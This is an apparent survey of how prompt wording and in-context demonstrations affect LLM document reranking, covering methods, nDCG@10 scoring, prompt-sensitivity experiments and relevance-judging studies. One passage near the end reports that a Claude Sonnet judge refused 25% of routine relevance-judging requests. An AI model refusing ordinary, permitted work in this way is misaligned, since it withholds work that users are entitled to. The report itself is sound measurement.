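# How Prompt Wording and In-Context Examples Change the Ranking Quality of Large Language Models

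## How language models rank documents and how the result is scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and researchers now use such models to rank search results by relevance. The model receives a prompt containing an instruction, the user's query and one or more documents. A program then uses the model's output to determine which documents answer the query best. The model's parameters, the numerical weights learned in training, stay fixed, and the prompt alone adapts it to ranking. This is called in-context learning. The prompt may include demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task with correct answers. Prompting with no demonstrations is called zero-shot prompting, and prompting with k demonstrations is called k-shot prompting.

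Because only the prompt adapts the model to the ranking task, changing the prompt changes the ranking. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers*, found that the wording sometimes mattered more than the choice of ranking method. Drozdov, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *PaRaDe*, found that using four or eight randomly chosen demonstrations instead of one barely improved the ranking. Both papers rank documents with a few standard procedures and score the results with one standard measure.

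### Two stages

Running a large model over every document in a search system takes too much computation. MS MARCO, the collection used in most experiments in this field, has 8.8 million passages. A faster method therefore first selects a short list, typically of 100 passages. This method is usually BM25, which scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight than common ones. The language model then reorders the list, a step called reranking.

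A reranker cannot recover a passage that BM25 missed, so the first stage limits the final result. Sachan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*, measured the first stage on Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users. BM25 put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 62.9% of the questions, and among its top 100 for 78.3%. A perfect reranker working on those 100 passages could therefore raise the top-20 figure to 78.3% at most. A longer list raises this limit, but running time grows in proportion to the length, and Sachan and colleagues found that the gains flattened. A list of 100 has become the convention, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, still use it in their main experiments with current open models.

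### Four ways to ask for a ranking

Ranking prompts fall into four families (pointwise, pairwise, listwise and setwise), and *SPD* (2026), a paper on faster reranking, still divides zero-shot methods this way. Take the query "how long do cooked lentils keep". A pointwise prompt holds a single passage:

> Passage: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. Query: how long do cooked lentils keep. Does the passage answer the query? Reply Yes or No.

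The program sends one such prompt for each candidate, so 100 candidates cost 100 model calls. It could simply collect the answers, but then dozens of passages would tie. It reads probabilities instead. Before a model outputs anything, it gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a raw score, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Relevance generation takes the logits of the two answer words, $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$, and scores document $d$ for query $q$ by

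$$s(q,d)=\Pr(\text{Yes}\mid q,d)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

With logits of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the score in this form. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), which introduced the RankGPT reranker, gives another version, in which the score is 1 + Pr(Yes) if the model outputs "Yes" and 1 − Pr(No) if it outputs "No". When the two probabilities add up to one, both versions produce the same order, because 1 − Pr(No) equals Pr(Yes) and the extra 1 only goes to the "Yes" passages, which already rank above the "No" passages.

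The other pointwise score, query likelihood, turns the question around. The prompt gives the passage and an instruction such as "Please write a question based on this passage". The model does not actually write one. The program feeds in the user's own query and reads off how probable the model finds each of its tokens. Sachan and colleagues justify this with Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(d\mid q)=\log p(q\mid d)+\log p(d)+c$$

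The constant $c$ is the same for every passage. If no passage is more likely than another before the query arrives, $\log p(d)$ is the same for all of them too, and ranking by $\log p(q\mid d)$ is enough. For a query with tokens $q_1,\dots,q_n$ the score is the sum

$$\ell(q\mid d)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(q_i\mid d,q_1,\dots,q_{i-1})$$

Suppose a query has three tokens, and a passage makes them 20%, 50% and 90% probable. The sum of their log probabilities is log 0.09, about −2.41. A second passage that makes the first token only 5% probable, with the other two unchanged, scores −3.79 and ranks lower. Sachan and colleagues divide the sum by the number of query tokens, which doesn't change the order because every candidate is scored on the same query. They also tried scoring the probability of the passage given the query, and that ranked passages worse than the first-stage retrievers did.

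Both pointwise scores share a weakness that Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, spell out. The scores come from separate calls, so a 0.82 for one passage has to mean the same as a 0.82 for another, although no prompt ever held the two together. Ranking needs only the relative order, which is an easier thing to ask for. Their alternative is the pairwise prompt:

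> Query: how long do cooked lentils keep. Which of these two passages answers it better? Passage A: Dried lentils last for years in a sealed jar. Passage B: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. Reply A or B.

Models can favour a passage because of where it stands in the prompt, so Qin and colleagues ask about every pair twice, with the order swapped. Document $d$ then earns a preference score against each opponent $d'$, and its total is the sum over all opponents:

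$$P(d\succ d')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if both orders favour } d\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if the two answers conflict}\\ 0 & \text{if both orders favour } d'\end{cases}\qquad S(d)=\sum_{d'\neq d}P(d\succ d')$$

With three passages, if X and Z each beat Y in both orders and the two answers comparing X with Z conflict, X and Z get 1.5 points each and Y gets none. BM25's order breaks the tie.

Comparing every pair of N candidates in both orders takes N² − N calls, which is 9,900 for a list of 100. Sorting algorithms avoid most of these calls, because a user rarely needs more than the top ten. Heap sort arranges the candidates in a tree in which every parent beats its children, removes the winner from the top, repairs the tree and repeats. Bubble sort works up the list from the bottom, swapping neighbours that are out of order, so each pass moves the best remaining candidate into place. Podolak, Janićijević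 and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, counted about 239 comparisons per query for heap sort and 870 for bubble sort when they picked the top 10 of 100 passages with Flan-T5-XXL, an open Google model with 11 billion parameters. Their token counts imply two prompts per comparison, one for each order, so the number of prompts is roughly double. Sorting also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A language model's judgements may not follow this rule, but Qin and colleagues found that the sorted rankings were still good in practice.

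A listwise prompt asks for the whole order at once:

> Rank these passages by how well they answer the query "how long do cooked lentils keep". A: Dried lentils last for years in a sealed jar. B: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. C: Lentils are rich in iron. Reply with the letters, best first, in the form C > A > B.

A hundred passages did not fit into one prompt for the models of 2023, so *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* describes a sliding window. The model first orders the passages at ranks 81 to 100, then those at 71 to 90, and so on to the top. The windows overlap by ten passages, so a good passage near the bottom can move all the way to the top. Ranking the list takes nine calls, fewer than any pointwise or pairwise scheme needs, but each call is long and the model has to generate a sequence of labels.

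Models can also leave passages out, repeat them, refuse the task, or give a different order when the same passages arrive in a different arrangement. When Qin and colleagues tried the RankGPT prompt on Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, very few of the outputs were usable. With their pairwise prompt, only about 0.02% of outputs had the wrong format. A program that receives an unusable list falls back on BM25's order, which makes the method sensitive to the initial ranking. When Qin and colleagues reversed the initial list, the quality of RankGPT's ranking with GPT-3.5 fell by half, while that of the all-pairs method with Flan-UL2 barely changed.

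Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*, proposed a compromise. A setwise prompt holds a few passages and asks only for the best one:

> Query: how long do cooked lentils keep. Which passage answers it best? A: Lentils are rich in iron. B: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. C: Dried lentils last for years in a sealed jar. Reply with one letter.

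Setwise prompting uses the same sorting algorithms, but each prompt can compare more passages. To put a tree of nine passages in order, Zhuang and colleagues need at least six pairwise comparisons, or two if one prompt can hold four passages. Podolak and colleagues measured about 130 prompts per query for setwise heap sort with Flan-T5-XXL. Sorting takes even less work if the program can read the logits, because the probabilities of the labels A, B and C already rank the passages in the prompt. One pass through the model then gives a complete ranking of those passages, which can never have the wrong format.

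Context windows have grown since then, and Li and colleagues put all 100 candidates into a single setwise prompt. If each call picks the best remaining passage, ten calls give a top ten. If each call picks both the best and the worst, fifty calls give a full ranking. Those fifty long calls took 42 seconds per query on average, compared with 24 seconds for the 123 short calls of ordinary setwise heap sort, which stops at the top ten.

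### What a demonstration looks like

A demonstration contains the same fields as the item the model has to judge, plus the correct answer. It sits between the instruction and that item, which comes last. A one-shot pointwise prompt reads:

> Decide whether the passage answers the query. Passage: Milk expands as it freezes, so leave room at the top of the bottle. Query: can you freeze milk. Answer: Yes. Passage: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. Query: how long do cooked lentils keep. Answer:

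The model's next token is then its judgement of the lentil passage. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* reproduces a four-shot prompt of this kind from HELM, a broad benchmark suite for language models. The prompt uses two queries, each with one "Yes" passage and one "No" passage.

For query likelihood, a demonstration is a passage followed by a query that the passage answers, with no label. Drozdov and colleagues write "You said:" before the passage and "I googled:" before the query, and they use only relevant pairs. When demonstrations $z_1,\dots,z_k$ precede the passage being scored, each term of the sum becomes $\log P(q_i\mid z_1,\dots,z_k,d,q_1,\dots,q_{i-1})$. The sum still runs over only the tokens of the user's query, so the demonstrations affect the score only by changing the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens.

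Sinhababu, Parry and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Prompting for Pairwise Ranking*, build a pairwise demonstration from a training query, a passage that answers it, and a "hard negative", a passage that looks plausible but is not relevant. They draw the negative from between ranks 100 and 200 of BM25's results for that query. They randomize the order of the two passages so that the correct label is not always the first.

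A setwise demonstration would need a query, several passages and the label of the best passage. A listwise demonstration would need a query, a full window of passages and their correct order. The standard setwise and listwise prompts include no demonstrations, partly because of their length. MS MARCO passages average 56 words, so a pairwise demonstration contains a little over 110 words of passage text, and a listwise demonstration with a window of 20 contains more than 1,100. Sinhababu and colleagues note that Flan-T5 accepts only 512 tokens of input, which leaves room for very few demonstrations even in the pairwise format.

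### Scoring a ranking with nDCG@10

Nearly every result in this literature is a value of nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain at rank 10. It starts from human judgements. Assessors give each passage a relevance grade for the query, often from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer). The measure adds up the grades of the top ten results and discounts each by its position:

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}\qquad\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

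Here $g_i$ is the grade of the passage at rank $i$, and IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible order. A passage counts in full at rank 1, half at rank 3, 29% at rank 10, and not at all below rank 10. The result lies between 0 and 1, and many papers multiply it by 100.

Suppose a query has three relevant passages, and BM25 places the one with grade 3 at rank 16, the one with grade 2 at rank 2 and the one with grade 1 at rank 5. The best passage lies outside the top ten and adds nothing:

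- BM25's order scores 2/log₂3 + 1/log₂6 = 1.26 + 0.39 = 1.65.
- The ideal order scores 3 + 2/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 3 + 1.26 + 0.50 = 4.76.
- nDCG@10 is therefore 1.65 / 4.76 = 0.35.

Now the model moves the best passage from rank 16 to rank 1, which pushes the other two down to ranks 3 and 6. The sum becomes 3 + 2/log₂4 + 1/log₂7 = 3 + 1 + 0.36 = 4.36, and nDCG@10 rises to 0.91. Some implementations replace the grade with 2^grade − 1, which gives the best passages more weight. With that formula, the same move raises nDCG@10 from 0.24 to 0.94.

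Papers report the mean score over all queries in a test set. With 43 queries, raising one query's score from 0.35 to 0.91 raises the mean by 0.013, so a difference of about 0.01 between two prompts can come from a single query.

### The test collections

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation programme for search systems, ran a Deep Learning track whose test sets have 43 queries for 2019 and 54 for 2020. These sets are small because assessors graded many passages for each query by hand. Both use the MS MARCO passages, which come from pages that the search engine Bing collected. MS MARCO also has about 503,000 training queries with known relevant passages, and researchers draw most of their demonstrations from these.

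BEIR is a suite of retrieval tasks on many subjects, including scientific claims, Covid-19 research, financial questions, news and debate arguments. Researchers use it to check whether a method that works on web search also works elsewhere. They rarely use all of it, and different papers use different tasks, so their BEIR averages are not comparable. For example, Qin and colleagues and Drozdov and colleagues each picked seven tasks, but only SciFact, the scientific-claims set, appears in both selections.

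All of these queries are several years old, so a model may have seen them, or their answers, during training. Qin and colleagues note that the Flan models' training data included a question-answering task from MS MARCO, though no ranking task. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) built a test set from queries that did not exist before May 2025 and found that language-model rerankers' advantage on familiar queries carried over only unevenly to new ones.

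Podolak and colleagues' results with Flan-T5-XXL on the two TREC sets show roughly the usual range. All methods rerank the same 100 BM25 passages with zero-shot prompts.

| Method | Prompts per query | nDCG@10, 2019 | nDCG@10, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0 | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| Pointwise, query likelihood | 100 | 0.507 | 0.490 |
| Pointwise, relevance generation | 100 | 0.643 | 0.633 |
| Listwise, model writes the order | 245 | 0.660 | 0.637 |
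| Pairwise, heap sort | about 480 | 0.708 | 0.698 |
| Setwise, heap sort | about 130 | 0.706 | 0.688 |

The listwise method needs 245 prompts here rather than nine because Flan-T5's short input limits each window to four passages and the program passes over the list several times. The query-likelihood score may be unreliable. Podolak and colleagues got 0.507, but Qin and colleagues report 0.620 for the same method, model and 2019 queries. The difference most likely comes from some detail of prompt format, truncation or code, and it is larger than the gap between pointwise relevance generation and the best method in the table. It is therefore much safer to compare scores within one paper than across papers.

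Newer models have improved these scores less than one might expect. Averaged over the two TREC sets, setwise heap sort scores 0.697 with Flan-T5-XXL. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran the same method with Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model, and got 0.730 with the 27-billion-parameter version and 0.514 with the smallest version, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

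## How much rewording the instruction changes ranking quality

Podolak and colleagues' scores for Flan-T5-XXL compare ranking methods that also use very different prompts, each written by the method's inventors. The pointwise prompt is a bare question, while the listwise RankGPT prompt tells the model that it is "an intelligent assistant", states the query both before and after the passages, prescribes an output format and forbids any explanation. A gap in nDCG@10 between the two could therefore come from the method or the wording. In June 2024, Sun and colleagues set out to separate these effects, using open models of up to 11 billion parameters.

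### A grid of 1,248 prompts

They split a ranking prompt into five components:

- the evidence, meaning the query and the passages
- the task instruction, which tells the model what to decide
- the output type, which fixes the form of the answer, such as Yes or No
- tone words, such as "Please" or a threat of punishment for mistakes
- a role, such as "You are RankGPT"

Two ordering choices complete the design. The query can stand before or after the passage, and the evidence can stand before or after the instruction. Two pointwise prompts in this style could read:

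> You are an expert in web search. Please decide whether the passage answers the query. Reply Yes or No. Query: how long do cooked lentils keep. Passage: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator.

> Passage: Cooked lentils stay good for about five days in the refrigerator. Query: how long do cooked lentils keep. Is the passage relevant to the query? Reply True or False.

Sun and colleagues combined wording options into prompts that a person would treat as the same question, so that they could isolate the effect of each option. There were six tone options (five wordings and none), a role or no role, and two ordering choices with two positions each, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The pairwise method had one instruction and one output format, which gave 48 prompts. Setwise had three combinations of instruction and output format (144 prompts), listwise had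 six (288), and pointwise had sixteen (768).

The experiment tested these prompts on three sizes of Flan-T5, on Mistral-7B and on Llama-3-8B. Rankings were scored with nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 and 2020 queries and on BEIR's Covid-19 set. The experiment took more than 12,400 GPU-hours and produced over 12,000 results.

In nearly every setting, at least one of the tested prompts beat the one published by the method's inventors. Scores varied most for the pointwise method, and its best prompts did about as well as those of the other methods. The best prompt depended on the method, the model and the dataset, and Sun and colleagues concluded that no prompt is best in every setting.

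### What the winning prompts have in common

The winning prompts give no evidence that tone words help. With five models and three datasets, each of the four methods has 15 winning prompts, and 49 of the 60 in total (82%) contain a tone word. Five of the six tone options include a tone word, so prompts drawn at random would contain one 83% of the time, or 50 times in 60.

Half of the prompts in the grid include a role, but among the winners a role appears in 80% of the pointwise prompts (12 of 15) and 13% of the listwise prompts (2 of 15). If roles made no difference and the 15 settings were independent, the probability of 12 or more winners with a role would be 1.8%, and the probability of 2 or fewer would be 0.4%. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the settings are far from independent. Three of the five models are sizes of Flan-T5, and two of the three datasets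 use the same passages. Checking several components for each of four methods will also produce some lopsided counts by chance. The preference for listwise prompts without a role is probably real, and the preference for pointwise prompts with one is plausible. The counts don't distinguish between role descriptions, which may have different effects.

Counting winners also ignores most of the data, since it uses only one of the 768 pointwise prompts in each setting. Pairing prompts gives a better estimate. Half of the prompts (384) include a role, and each has a counterpart that differs only in lacking the role. The average difference in ranking quality within these pairs estimates the effect of the role, and chance variation from any single prompt nearly cancels out.

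### The best of many prompts

Luck also affects the comparison between methods. The TREC 2019 set has only 43 queries, and a prompt that happens to suit them will score higher than it would on other queries of the same kind. Write the observed score of prompt $i$ as

$$s_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the score the prompt would get with an unlimited supply of such queries, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that all $n$ prompts for a method are equally good, so that every $\mu_i$ equals $\mu$. The best observed score still lies above $\mu$, because taking the maximum picks out the luckiest prompt:

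$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i s_i\right]=\mu+\sigma\,m_n$$

If the luck is normally distributed and independent across prompts, $m_n$ is about 2.2 for 48 prompts and 3.2 for 768. The pointwise method would then score almost one standard deviation higher than the pairwise method even if the two were equally good.

Independence is too strong an assumption. All prompts face the same queries, and a query with no good passage in BM25's list lowers every score together. To allow for this, let a share $\rho$ of the variance of the luck be common to all prompts:

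$$\varepsilon_i=\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the luck that all prompts share and $e_i$ is the luck of prompt $i$ alone. The shared part raises or lowers every method equally, so the inflation of the maximum shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_n$. For example, take $\rho$ = 0.75 and $\sigma$ = 0.04, which is the value for 43 queries if scores vary between queries with a standard deviation of 0.26.

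| Method | Prompts in the grid | $m_n$ | Inflation of the best nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 768 | 3.2 | 0.063 |
| Listwise | 288 | 2.9 | 0.057 |
| Setwise | 144 | 2.6 | 0.053 |
| Pairwise | 48 | 2.2 | 0.045 |

On these assumptions, choosing the winners on the test queries favours pointwise over pairwise by about 0.02. With Flan-T5-XXL, Podolak and colleagues measured a gap between pairwise and setwise heap sort of 0.002 on the 2019 queries and 0.010 on the 2020 queries, so a difference in the number of prompts could easily reverse the order of these two methods. They measured a gap of 0.065 between pointwise relevance generation and pairwise heap sort, which is too large for this effect alone to close.

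The same reasoning weakens two of the study's other findings. If 768 pointwise prompts were equally good, a published prompt among them would come first in about one of every 768 settings. Some other prompt would therefore beat it on almost any test set, whether or not that prompt was any better on the next one. Equally good prompts would also produce different winners across settings, so the lack of a universal winner does not by itself show that models need different wordings. If some wordings do suit particular models, prompts that do well with one model on one set of queries should keep doing well with that model on new queries.

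Luck explains only part of the pointwise advantage. Searching 768 prompts also gives a better chance of finding one that really is better, especially since the pointwise prompts combine instructions and output formats in sixteen ways and the pairwise prompts in only one. This gain is real, but some of it reflects the extra effort spent on pointwise prompts, and fifteen more pairwise instructions might have raised the pairwise maximum too. The number of prompts also affects the spread of scores. Even among equally good prompts, the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number tested, and under the assumptions above it would be about 0.13 for pointwise and 0.09 for pairwise. The pointwise prompts also varied in ways that the pairwise prompts did not, so their wider spread doesn't prove that pointwise ranking is inherently more sensitive to wording. There is still a good mechanical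 reason to expect that it is, related to how programs read the answers.

A fairer comparison would try the same number of prompts for each method, choose the best prompt for each on one set of queries, and report its score on another. Without such a comparison, the safest conclusion from the grid is the one Sun and colleagues put first, that wording can change nDCG@10 by as much as a change of method does. A small gap between methods that were each tested with only one prompt is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

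Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, reached a similar conclusion from a much narrower change. They kept pointwise scoring but gave the model a longer scale of relevance grades. The gap between pointwise and listwise ranking shrank, and for many combinations of model and dataset it was no longer statistically significant. Because they changed one feature for a stated reason, their result is less affected by selecting the best of hundreds of variants.

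Current comparisons of rerankers usually hold the prompt fixed. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an open search system for AI agents, uses one listwise prompt from the RankLLM software package for Gemma-4, Qwen3.8 and GPT-6.1 Sol. RankLLM supplies this template for Qwen models. For Gemma-4 the researchers removed a line that only Qwen models understand, and for GPT-6.1 Sol they also merged the system message (the part of a prompt that sets general behaviour) into the user's message. Sharing a template is a reasonable way to avoid tuning the prompt for a favoured model, and it removes the bias from picking the best score among many wordings. However, it tests each model with only one wording, which can favour one model if the best wording differs between models.

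### Prompts for judging relevance

More recent evidence on wording comes from the related task of relevance judging, where search researchers now use language models to produce the labels that human assessors used to write. Several groups have measured how those labels change with the prompt. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* that judging and reranking are the same kind of prediction. They turned eight trained rerankers into judges, for instance by using a reranker's "true" or "false" output as a label. These judges matched or beat UMBRELA, a leading judging prompt that runs on GPT-4o, in about 40% to 50% of comparisons.

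Rewording a prompt can change a model's relevance labels without changing its ranking. Suppose a model gives three passages relevance scores of 0.82, 0.55 and 0.30 under one prompt, and 0.60, 0.45 and 0.10 under another. If every score above 0.5 counts as relevant, the middle passage loses its relevant label under the second prompt, but the order of the passages stays the same. Results on relevance judging therefore show how wording can affect a model's decisions, but not how much it changes nDCG@10.

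*VAP3*, a draft paper on predicting whether a prompt will work, describes a 2024 workshop exercise in which research groups wrote prompts for the same model and the same judging task. Agreement with human labels differed significantly between prompts. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) studied this variation in a controlled setting. They gave the same guidelines to 15 people who had published on information retrieval and to 15 language models, and asked each to write prompts for three tasks: labelling a passage as relevant or not, grading it from 0 to 3, and choosing the better of two passages. They dropped the prompts of three people and three models as unusable, which left 72 prompts, 12 from people and 12 from models for each task. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion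 then used these prompts to judge passages from the TREC Deep Learning sets of 2020 and 2021.

For labels and grades, Arabzadeh and Clarke measured agreement with the human assessors by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If the model and the assessors each mark a fifth of the passages as relevant, they would agree on 68% of passages by chance. If they actually agree on 82%, kappa is 0.14 / 0.32, or 0.44. For choices between two passages, Arabzadeh and Clarke asked each question twice with the order swapped, and counted a success only if the model picked the better passage both times. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation over prompts, where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance they report.

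| Judge | Prompts written by | Relevant or not (κ) | Grade 0 to 3 (κ) | Better of two (share correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | models | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± under 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | people | 0.27 ± 0.31 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | models | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | people | 0.17 ± 0.20 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | models | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.12 |
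| Mistral 7B | people | 0.24 ± 0.23 | 0.00 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.27 |

Grading has the smallest standard deviations in these figures, although Arabzadeh and Clarke describe it as the task most sensitive to the prompt. For the small models, both can be true because their kappa for grading is close to zero with nearly every prompt, so it varies little in absolute terms but a lot relative to its mean. Arabzadeh and Clarke also describe GPT-4o as stable across most prompts. That holds for the prompts that models wrote, but with the prompts that people wrote, its scores on labels and choices vary more than those of either small model.

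The largest of these standard deviations probably reflects prompts that failed outright. When GPT-4o chose between two passages using prompts written by people, the mean was 0.578 and the variance was 0.139. If each prompt had either matched the 0.849 that the model-written prompts reached or scored zero, the same mean would imply a variance of 0.157. Most of the variation is therefore consistent with about two thirds of the prompts working well and the rest hardly working at all. Arabzadeh and Clarke had already cleaned up wordy answers, such as a full sentence where the prompt wanted a 1, and dropped the prompts that still gave no usable output. Competent prompts for GPT-4o may differ little from each other, and avoiding prompts that fail may matter more than refining those that work.

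No prompt did best with all three judges, which fits what Sun and colleagues found for ranking. UMBRELA came closest, grading well with every model. Its prompt breaks relevance into finer aspects, such as whether the passage matches the query's intent and whether it is trustworthy. Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest that this structure keeps a model from applying its own definition of relevance.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from reading the answer

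If broken prompts cause much of the variation, part of the problem may be how a program reads the model's answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this for question answering in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the answer letters, regardless of what the model would have written. The alternative lets the model write its answer and uses another model to judge whether it matches the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 with the conventional method and 0.005 with the alternative.

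Pointwise rerankers score passages using token probabilities. Relevance generation, for example, compares the logits of "Yes" and "No" even if the prompt has led the model to begin its answer with "The passage" or "Based on". The logits of two unlikely words may then be a poor measure of relevance. This mechanism is the reason to expect pointwise scores to vary widely across prompts, and output formats varied more in the pointwise prompts than in any others.

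The argument of Hua and colleagues does not remove the problem for a search system, however. In question answering, a better reader can recover the right answer from an oddly worded response, but pointwise ranking orders documents by the model's probabilities, since written answers alone would leave too many ties. Their check with human annotators also shows that a stable average can hide unstable answers. The annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. They gave the same verdict on all twelve answers for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The mean nDCG@10 over a test set could likewise stay level while rewording improves the rankings for some queries and harms others.

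### Current models

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. It compares 25 judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, on four tasks. In one task, the judge chooses the more relevant of two passages. The 250 pairs for this task come from the Covid-19 set that Sun and colleagues used, and in each pair human assessors had graded one passage fully relevant and rejected the other. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first passage gets only half of them right.

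Models can give different answers to the very same prompt, and a simple comparison of two wordings would count this noise as sensitivity. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent each item to the judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. The cost of rewording is the difference between two rates of agreement:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}}-A_{\text{repeated}}$$

If a judge agrees with itself on 99% of the items when it sees the same prompt again, and on 93% when the wording changes, the effect of rewording is −0.06. The table shows the relevance task for seven of the judges. Subtracting one agreement column from the other does not give exactly the listed effect, because Bellibatlu and colleagues compute the effect from only one of the two passage orders.

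| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, reworded | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.968 | 0.960 | +0.008 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.992 | 0.982 | −0.012 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.994 | 0.972 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.998 | 0.964 | −0.036 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.974 | 0.838 | −0.070 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.896 | −0.072 |
| Mistral Small | 0.922 | 0.840 | −0.114 |

Averaged over the judges, rewording changed an extra 3.4 verdicts in 100. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 in 100 as the smallest effect they considered important. Several judges come from the same company and probably behave similarly, and once the analysis accounted for this, the relevance result no longer clearly exceeded that threshold. Model size did not predict stability. The rewording effects for the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters were −0.032, −0.004 and −0.036.

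Ratings were much less stable than choices. When the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, the average change from rewording was −0.181, about five times the drop on the relevance task. The two tasks differ in more than answer format, but the result is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that pairwise scores vary less than pointwise ones.

These figures measure only consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a perfect score. They also probably understate how often verdicts change on difficult pairs, since choosing between a fully relevant passage and a rejected one is fairly easy. Ranking the top ten depends on closer comparisons, although mistakenly swapping two nearly equal passages lowers nDCG@10 only slightly. A method that compares all pairs of 100 passages in both orders uses each passage in 198 prompts, so an extra 3.4% comes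 to about seven changed answers per passage. If the changes go in both directions, they mostly cancel, but a wording that made the model favor longer passages, for example, would push them all the same way.

Refusals and malformed answers were a bigger problem than wording for one of the judges. On the Covid-19 pairs, a Claude Sonnet model refused 25% of requests and gave malformed answers to 22%. When the prompt stayed the same, it repeated its own judgment on only 79% of items, which was too low for Bellibatlu and colleagues to interpret the effect of rewording on it. A reranker with this problem would lose many passages before the choice of instruction mattered.

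A prompt test can also easily make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template for a different task, fact checking, reversed the meaning of the answer and so inflated every judge's disagreement. The current version may have a milder form of this problem, because nobody independent checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement. In the relevance task, the query also appears 46% of the way through one template and 9% of the way through another, so some of the measured effect may come from the order of the parts, which Sun and colleagues treated as a separate choice.

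### Instructions that should change the ranking

All of these experiments reword an instruction without changing its meaning, so an ideal reranker would produce the same ranking each time. A user may also add a condition, such as that the page be written for children or come from a particular source, and then the ranking ought to change. *Every Clause Counts* (2026) reports results on InfoSearch, a benchmark of such conditions, where the WISE score rises when the ranking changes in the direction the condition requires. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 33.5 on average, and RankZephyr, the highest-scoring open reranker, scored 14.5. Without any added condition, GPT-4o ranked well, with an nDCG@10 of 83.8 out of 100.

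GPT-4o responded to some conditions much more than to others. It scored 63.0 on required keywords and 53.1 on document language, which a model can check by reading the text, but 10.2 on length and 7.4 on intended audience. A reranker can therefore change its order when "Please" is added to the prompt, yet barely react when the user asks for pages that children can read. DMReranker, a reranker that splits the instruction into small questions about each document and multiplies the answers, averaged 50.9 and scored 52.1 on intended audience.

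## How role descriptions and answer words act on the relevance score

Sun and colleagues' grid shows that wording can change nDCG@10, but not how it does so. With pointwise relevance generation, everything the prompt does to a passage's score passes through one number, the gap between the logits of the two answer words:

$$\Delta(q,d)=z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}},\qquad s(q,d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta(q,d)}}$$

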